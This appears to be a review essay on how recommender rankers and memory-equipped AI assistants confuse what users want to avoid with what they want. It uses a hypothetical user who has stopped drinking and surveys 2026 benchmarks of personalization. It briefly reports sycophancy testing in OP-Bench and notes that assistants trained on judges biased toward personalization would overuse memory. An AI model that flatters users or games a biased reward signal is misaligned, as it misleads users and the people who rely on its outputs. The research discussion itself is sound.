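*DrEM* (2026) gives indirect evidence that survey answers make behavioural data less misleading. Its method for correcting noisy labels raised follows by 1.2 percent in a ranker without survey data but by only 0.46 percent in Kuaishou's survey-based ranker. The paper's explanation is that the survey had already removed some of the noise. But time in the app rose by about the same amount in both rankers, so the evidence is mixed.

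In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention is a better measure of welfare than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But real people also open apps out of habit. One of Guo and colleagues' participants said they often opened Instagram without knowing why.

A one-week test can also give the wrong answer. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking for one group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

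### Objections to relying on surveys

Very few people answer these questions. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 percent of views, and people respond to fewer than 2 percent of those questions, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched 4,600 videos a month would answer less than once every two months.

A platform can survey a random sample instead of everyone and weight the answers to correct for who responds, but weighting corrects only for what the platform has measured. Bakhshi and colleagues had between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each question and weighted them by age, region and activity, among other things. Suppose one in ten viewers of diet videos wants fewer of them, and these viewers answer 1 percent of surveys while the others answer 2 percent. Only about 5 percent of the answers will then come from viewers who want fewer. If these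 viewers don't differ from the others in age, region, activity or anything else used in the weighting, weighting won't correct this.

People may also describe the person they would like to be, as when someone asks for documentaries and then never watches one. This is partly true, but the answers aren't simply virtuous, since the tweets that Milli and colleagues' participants said they wanted were still hostile to the other political side. If the answers were mostly wishful, rankings based on them would also probably lose users, but in the published tests they didn't. A wish that someone fails to live up to can still be a good guide to what they want the system to do, particularly when they are asking for help avoiding something.

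For people avoiding a subject, the most serious objection to a survey predictor is that it can rely on engagement. Meta's model takes the main ranker's engagement predictions as inputs, along with features of the user and the video. If those inputs are the same for an avoider and an enthusiast, the model will predict the same survey answer for both. Collecting more survey answers won't help the model distinguish them, just as a longer viewing log didn't help in the earlier constructed example.

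One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictors typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explain about 4 percent of the variation.

The remedy is to give the predictor inputs that help distinguish wanting something from wanting to avoid it, such as a person's refusals, earlier answers and writing. The team should also measure accuracy separately on videos that people finished but said they didn't want. These videos are a small minority, so overall accuracy can hide complete failure on them.

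The usual way of validating a survey can make this problem worse. Li, He and colleagues checked their question by confirming that satisfied people engaged more than average with the video and dissatisfied people engaged less. This is a sensible way to check that most people understood the question, but it treats someone who watches to the end and answers "dissatisfied" as evidence against the survey, even though the platform may have the most to learn from that person's answer.

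People who regret a viewing session don't always want to see less of its subject. Someone who watches gardening videos until two in the morning may regret the lost sleep and still want gardening videos the next afternoon. The session studies suggest that much regret is of this kind, because it depends on whether people stayed longer than they intended and what they gave up to stay. A stopping point or a reminder would help these people more than removing the subject. Someone may also want less of a subject without regretting the few seconds they spent on it.

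If someone expresses regret, a platform can tell these cases apart by asking a follow-up question with answers such as "less of this subject", "less of this account", "this video was poor" and "I've watched enough for now". Only the first answer should lower the person's predicted interest in the subject.

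## Assistants that remember what people say

A survey has to offer people ready-made reasons for not wanting something, while people who talk to an AI assistant often give their own. They might say that they have stopped drinking or that a diet made them ill, which makes it clear what they want to avoid. But many assistants now keep notes on their users and draw on them weeks later, and by then an assistant can lose track of whether the user wanted something or wanted to avoid it.

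### From a remark to a later answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, describe how assistants with memory usually work:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads past conversations and writes short statements about the user, such as "is vegetarian".
2. **Store.** The system saves these statements outside the model.
3. **Retrieve.** When the user asks something new, the system compares embeddings of the question and the statements, and selects the most similar statements.
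4. **Answer.** The system adds the selected statements to the prompt, and the model answers.

The answering model therefore often receives a few extracted lines without the conversation they came from. Tan and colleagues measured how much this changes the answers. They built 1,000 chat histories, each containing a preference from a real conversation. They paired each history with an open-ended question on a related topic that didn't call for that preference. Six language models answered every question ten times.

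Without memory, all ten answers were essentially the same for about 6 percent of the questions. Putting the whole history in the prompt raised this to 9.5 percent, while the five memory systems raised it to about 34 percent on average. Extracting and retrieving a preference seems to give it far more influence than it has as one remark in a long history.

One paper illustrates the risk with a user who expresses frustration with immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that has stored the frustration may keep suggesting negative stories about people from abroad. The user may want those stories or may be tired of the whole subject, and the stored frustration doesn't show which.

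### A user who has stopped drinking

Suppose a user, Dana, writes in October: "I've stopped drinking. I used to spend every Friday night at the wine bar, and I still miss it. Can you help me tell my friends?" In December she asks the assistant to suggest plans for Friday night. Its answer depends a good deal on what it stored in October.

| Stored statement | What it leaves out | Likely suggestion |
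|---|---|---|
| "Interested in wine bars" | That she wants to avoid them | A wine tasting |
| "Spends Friday nights at the wine bar" | That the habit has ended | Her old bar |
| "Has stopped drinking" | Whether she minds being in a bar | A bar with alcohol-free cocktails |
| "Has stopped drinking, misses the wine bar, wants other things to do on Fridays" | Very little | A film or a climbing session |

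The first statement turns a mention into a preference and reverses its direction.

Even a system that stores the right statement may not retrieve it. Suppose it has saved "Friday night wine bar" and "has stopped drinking alcohol", and compares each with the request "plans for Friday night" by counting shared words. The first shares two words with the request, for a cosine similarity of 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. The second shares none and scores 0. If the system retrieves only the closest statement, the model receives Dana's old habit but not the fact that she has given it up. Modern embeddings would do better than word counts because they can relate drinking to nights out, but they often fail to distinguish clearly between being for something and being against it.

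To tell whether a memory has had the opposite of its intended effect, we need to know what the assistant would have suggested without it. Suppose it suggests a place centred on alcohol in 30 of 100 answers when it has no memory of Dana. If remembering what she said raises that to 60, the system has made a sign error. If the number stays at 30, the system has failed to use what she said, and if it falls to 2, the memory is working. Bringing up her drinking when she asks about her tax return would be a different fault, over-personalization, even if the assistant describes her wishes correctly.

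### Memories that don't matter to the question

Many benchmarks of assistant memory mainly test whether a system can recall and apply what users have told it. Several published in 2026 also test whether it uses irrelevant memories. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether models can tell when a stored preference doesn't apply. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. The model must either ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. The test set has 953 human-checked cases.

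The table shows how often people and models ignored irrelevant preferences. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it ignores all of them.

| | One irrelevant preference | Three to eight irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 0% |

Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they pay closer attention to everything in the prompt. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 in both columns, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all with a single preference. Four models from three developers can't establish a trend, and all four are now old. The results show more clearly that every model used memories far too readily. Guessing among the three options would have scored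 33 percent in the first column, and only DeepSeek-V3 beat that.

Telling a model to judge whether each memory applied lowered accuracy from 55 to 24 percent on failure cases from a commercial assistant. The paper's own method, RP-Reasoner, raised it to 83 percent. It lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would have phrased each one, and compares those phrasings with the actual request. It also ranks the possible meanings by how plausible they are given the memories stored about the user, then picks the one with the best combined rank.

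Inferring what someone wants from hints in their request works better for tastes than for exclusions. Someone who wants loud music will often hint at it, so a request without a hint is some evidence that they don't want it. But Dana has already told the assistant that she has stopped drinking, and she shouldn't have to repeat it every Friday. A system that reasons this way should still apply the exclusions people have stated, even when a request doesn't hint at them.

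*OP-Bench* (2026) tests for irrelevance too, along with repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across its 1,700 cases, over-personalization was widespread once models had memory. Existing methods for correcting it helped only a little and often made useful personalization worse.

### Preferences that systems can recall but don't act on

An assistant can also answer as if the user had never said anything. *Know It, Act on It*, published in July (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people. Each preference appeared in three versions: stated outright, mentioned in passing or only implied. The researchers then gave each system a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic.

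When users stated a preference outright, most systems could repeat it, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so 99 percent of the time. But even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. In the paper's opening example, a user reveals a peanut allergy in an email the assistant is polishing, and the assistant later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

Remarks in passing were the hardest to recall. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 49 percent on them, compared with 80 percent on preferences that users only implied. Implied preferences came up in conversations about related matters, which gave the system more clues than a single aside. This is a problem for people like Dana, who may mention that they have stopped drinking while asking for help with something else.

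Systems acted least often on health preferences, followed by emotional ones, even though they recalled the emotional ones best. Feng, Ma and Chersoni suggest that these preferences take more reasoning to apply. It is obvious what to recommend to someone who likes Thai food, but less obvious how stress at work should change advice about productivity.

The researchers replayed 722 failures from Mem0, the best-performing dedicated memory system, to find their causes. They first gave the model the original conversation, which fixed 31 percent of the failures, so in those cases the system had not retrieved the right material. Giving it the preference itself fixed another 53 percent, which suggests that the model had not understood what the conversation implied. In the remaining 16 percent, the model had the preference in plain words and still didn't act on it. When users had stated the preference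 outright, the largest cause was failed retrieval, at 49 percent, as with Dana's statement in the word-count example.

All the dedicated memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current assistants should do better. The design is still useful because it compares each answer with one from the same model without memory. However, the judges recorded only whether memory had improved the answer, so memories that had no effect and memories that made the answer worse both counted as failures. With a third verdict, "worse than without memory", the same test could count sign errors.

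### Exclusions that people state

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) comes closest to measuring direction. The benchmark has 200 synthetic users, built from more than a million anonymised engagement records from Meta and given invented chats, posts and calendars. Where relevant, an assistant fails outright if it brings up a topic the user has rejected. The table gives the range of scores for the eight combinations of model and memory tested.

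| Test | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follow a request for more or less of a topic, one day, three days and a week later | 73–78 |
| Notice that a preference has changed or expired | 57–80 |
| Keep personal details out of an answer where they would be unwelcome or the user has excluded them | 60–83 |
| Answer a question without revealing a sensitive event in the user's life | 38–77 |

The first test is the most relevant to someone avoiding a subject, but it combines requests for more with requests for less. A system could be good at following requests for more and bad at following requests for less, and readers couldn't tell from the score. The scores also measure how well the system ordered a list of posts, so a score of 78 doesn't mean it obeyed 78 percent of requests.

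A more serious problem is that the benchmark's record of what users want comes partly from behaviour. Jiang and colleagues sensibly refuse to infer a dislike from a single skipped post, and require repeated evidence for every preference. But they treat lingering on a post or watching most of a video as positive evidence, worth half a point each time. A long-term preference inferred from such evidence needs 50 points. If someone watched a hundred diet videos to the end, the answer key could therefore record that they like diet videos, and a system that made the same sign error would get credit for it.

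The last test in the table covers events such as divorce, bereavement and recovery from addiction. It measures discretion, which can seem to conflict with respecting an exclusion. If the assistant ignores the fact that Dana has stopped drinking, it may suggest a bar, but if it explains why it left out bars, it may embarrass her in front of a friend. The best response is to suggest a film, using the memory without mentioning it.

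Personal agents now act on such inferences without being asked. They scored between 32 and 64 on the benchmark's test of whether they stay silent about a sensitive event.

### Whether model judges notice

Researchers often use language models to grade these tests, which works only if the graders recognise the mistakes. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) checks whether they do, using 403 invented scenarios. Each has a correct answer and a flawed one, and the grader has to say whether an answer uses the user's history properly, too little or too much. The table shows results for two of the nine kinds of mistake. An "unsupported inference" assumes something the user never said or endorsed, and an "explicit violation" breaks a firm requirement.

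| Judge | Recognised unsupported inferences | Recognised explicit violations | Wrongly faulted correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 45% | 25% |
| GLM-5 | 86% | 53% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86% | 57% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 23% | 3% |

Most of the judges were good at noticing inferences that the user had never endorsed. This may be partly because these mistakes are visible in the answer itself, as judges recognised 75 percent of them on average without reading the history. Explicit violations were much harder to notice, though the figures each seem to be based on fewer than 50 answers.

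The judges often detected a problem but misdiagnosed it, labelling 27 percent of the answers that used too little of the user's history as using too much. If Dana's assistant suggested a wine bar, for example, such a judge might label the answer as relying too heavily on her past. A developer who trained the assistant on that label would teach it to use its memories of her less, even though its mistake was ignoring one of them.

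People recognised 94 percent of the answers that used too little history but only 56 percent of those that used too much. Whether an answer is too personal is partly a matter of taste, but it is usually clear when an assistant has disregarded a request. Human graders, at least, should therefore find exclusions easier to grade reliably than over-personalization.

The benchmarks differ in whether they would reveal that an assistant had used Dana's memory in reverse.

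| Study | What it mainly measures | Would it reveal a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Loss of variety | No |
| *OP-Bench* | Irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy | No |
| Feng, Gan and colleagues | Irrelevance | No. A model can correctly say that a preference should dominate and then apply it backwards |
| Feng, Ma and Chersoni | Failure to use a preference | Only as a failure, which could also mean that memory had no effect |
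| Jiang and colleagues | Several things, including respect for exclusions | Yes, if the user stated the exclusion, but not its cause |
| Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues | The reliability of judges | Not directly, but it shows whether judges notice broken requirements |

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests whether a stored preference for short answers makes assistants leave out critical information by comparing prompts that differ only in the information they give the assistant about the user. A team could do the same with three versions of Dana's memory: "has stopped drinking", "enjoys wine" and nothing about alcohol.

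Suppose each version gets 400 varied requests, and alcohol appears in 30 percent of answers with no memory and 40 percent with the memory "has stopped drinking". The standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If the memory "enjoys wine" also gives 40 percent, the system is responding to the topic of alcohol regardless of whether the person wants it or wants to avoid it.

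### Complaints as training data

Developers can also use conversations to improve the assistant for everyone. One way is to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The reactions people write in a chat are a tempting source of data for the reward model, because users can complain just by sending another message.

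But a complaint also makes the chat longer. Dana might send two messages, a request and a thank-you, if she gets a good answer immediately, but five if she has to object to three lists of bars. A developer who counted messages as engagement would rate the longer chat more highly. This example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that any company trains its assistant this way.

The next table shows four ways Dana might react to a list of bars. Each adds one message to the chat.

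| Dana's next message | Tone | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| "I told you I don't drink." | Negative | Leave out alcohol from now on |
| "Plans for Friday night?" (again) | Neutral | The list was no use, or she wants more options |
| "Ha, the old me would have loved these!" | Positive | She doesn't want them now |
| "Which of these does food?" | Neutral | She may accept a bar if she can eat there |

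Reading the messages for tone alone would reverse the meaning of the third one. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied whether it helps to use what people say in their reactions, not just whether a reaction is positive or negative. The reactions came from two large collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS. Training on their content improved answers to short questions written by people, but not to longer and more complex ones. The researchers describe this kind of feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy as a training signal.

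Attention is a noisy signal in chats too. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also argues that systems should learn from users because their feedback contains information that language models miss. But a reader's eyes may rest on a sentence because it is helpful, confusing or upsetting, so a reward model that learns from gaze could bring the problems of watch time into chat.

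In her complaint, Dana criticizes one answer and gives an instruction about herself. The assistant should save the instruction to its memory of her right away. Her criticism is safe to use for training only if the reward model is also told that she has stopped drinking. Otherwise the model may learn that lists of bars are bad answers for anyone who asks about Friday night, or it may learn to penalize something irrelevant, such as the length of the list.

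### Storing the direction and the reason

An assistant is less likely to mistake a wish to avoid something for a wish to have it if its memory records more than a topic. In November, *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that stores each claim about a user with its evidence, scope and status. The scope defines where the claim applies, so a wine bought as a gift needn't be treated as the buyer's own taste. The status marks the claim as active, replaced by a later one or withdrawn.

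An assistant needs to distinguish a replaced claim from a withdrawn one to tell whether a user wants something or wants to avoid it. If Dana says she has started drinking again, her wishes have changed. If she says "forget what I told you about drinking", she may only want the assistant to stop using the information. A system that deletes the record in both cases could start suggesting bars after either statement.

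Lu and colleagues illustrate their approach, HabitusMem, with a user who has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine and then asks for a bottle without naming a brand. An agent that receives fragments of past purchases and a bad review may order the wrong wine or none. HabitusMem instead records that the user likes mid-priced reds and rejects that brand.

They tested the system on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users with long histories, some of whom had changed their minds or asked the assistant to forget something. With one of the two models they used, the system answered 53.7 percent correctly, compared with 48.9 percent for the best rival memory system and 56.9 percent for a model that received the full history.

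Writing a fresh set of memories for each request contributed more to that gain than the extra fields did. A version trained to write plain sentences scored only 1.3 points lower with one model and 1.9 points lower with the other, but when the researchers hid the request from the system, accuracy fell to about 40 percent. They also say that withdrawn preferences remain a particular weakness. In this test the system read only the beginning of each history, so it could miss a later change of mind.

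HabitusMem has no separate fields for direction or reason, although the wording of a claim can express both. Adding them would make the direction easier to check. Dana's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Alcohol and bars |
| Direction | Less |
| Reason | Has stopped drinking and misses the wine bar |
| Evidence | Her own words, 14 October |
| Scope | Her own plans, not gifts or questions about other people |
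| Status | Active |
| Mention it? | Only if she raises it |

Someone's reason for avoiding a thing helps show what else to exclude. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, give the example of someone who keeps rejecting horror films but explains that they dislike jump scares and enjoy psychological horror. Without that explanation, a system may remove the whole genre. In Dana's case, missing the wine bar is a reason not to suggest even its alcohol-free cocktails.

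Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose measuring a "dislike avoidance rate", the share of recommendations that include nothing the user has said they dislike. If two of ten suggestions for Dana involve alcohol, the rate is 80 percent. They report no results, and the rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, since an assistant with no memory of Dana might score 70 percent and one that suggested only museums would score 100.

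Besides keeping a good record, the assistant has to retrieve it when it answers. Because Dana's request doesn't mention alcohol, searching her memories for similar text may miss the exclusion. It might be safer to draft the answer first and then compare the draft with her active exclusions. A draft that suggests a wine tasting is much more similar to "no alcohol or bars" than her request was. None of these studies tests this method, but it would target the retrieval failures that Feng, Ma and Chersoni found.

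### Asking first and letting people edit

When it's unclear whether someone wants something or wants to avoid it, the assistant can ask. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an assistant for tasks such as booking cinema tickets that asks people about their preferences and stores only those they express in words, not those implied by selecting an option. Dana could therefore open a wine bar's page to check where her friends are meeting without the system recording an interest in wine bars. But a new preference overwrites a conflicting old one, so the stored preferences may not show whether the person changed their mind or made an exception.

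Constant questions would be tiresome, so a designer has to decide when the assistant should ask. Suppose suggesting a bar to someone who is trying not to drink does 20 times as much harm as asking an unnecessary question. Asking is then worthwhile whenever there is more than a 5 percent chance that the assistant has mistaken a wish to avoid drinking for an interest in it. For a preference between two pizza toppings, the assistant might as well guess. The question should be neutral, such as "Is there anything you'd like me to leave out?", because "Are you still not drinking?" could be intrusive.

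Assistants can also let people see and correct their stored memories. Dana could then fix "Interested in wine bars", but she would have to look at the list first, and a correct list doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT conversations and could edit them before the test. They then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with their memories and one without.

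| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

People did not consistently prefer the personalised answers, even though they could correct their profiles, and they liked the answers less when the model used memories more readily. The researchers selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results don't describe everyday use. The study also didn't compare edited profiles with unedited ones, so it can't show how much editing helps.

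### Reward models that judge the use of memory

The same October study found that automatic judges are biased towards personalisation. Where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer that used memory 45 percent of the time. A language model acting as judge chose it 67 percent of the time, and an existing reward model 81 percent. An assistant trained to score well with either judge would learn to use what it remembers about people more than they want.

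The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the participants' own choices. For each pair of answers, the model computes twelve differences, x, such as which answer is longer and which makes more unwarranted assumptions about the user. It estimates the probability that the person prefers the answer with memory as σ(b + w·x), where σ is the logistic function and training sets the constant b and the weights w. The model predicted 72.8 percent of clear preferences correctly, compared with 58.1 percent for the language-model judge and 55 percent for always choosing the answer without memory. When people repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer in 74 percent of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference, so there may be little room for improvement on these data.

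The two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer. The three memory features came next, and using them raised accuracy from 67.0 to 72.8 percent. Two of them measure whether the answer's assumptions about the user are justified, so they could penalise an answer that assumes Dana still goes to wine bars.

The third, memory relevance, could have the opposite effect. It measures how relevant the retrieved memories are to the question, without considering either answer. "Has stopped drinking" is highly relevant to plans for Friday night, so this feature would favour the answer with memory whether it suggested a film or a wine tasting. An increase of one standard deviation in relevance multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.5. A feature that checks whether each answer follows the stated direction would fix this, but the model would need examples to learn from.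 Participants were told to leave out sensitive information, so the data probably contain few cases like Dana's.

The researchers tested the reward model only on stored pairs of answers and have not yet used it to train an assistant. Before that, a team could add pairs in which both answers use the same memory but only one correctly reflects whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. Such pairs would keep the reward model from doing well just by judging how much memory an answer should use.
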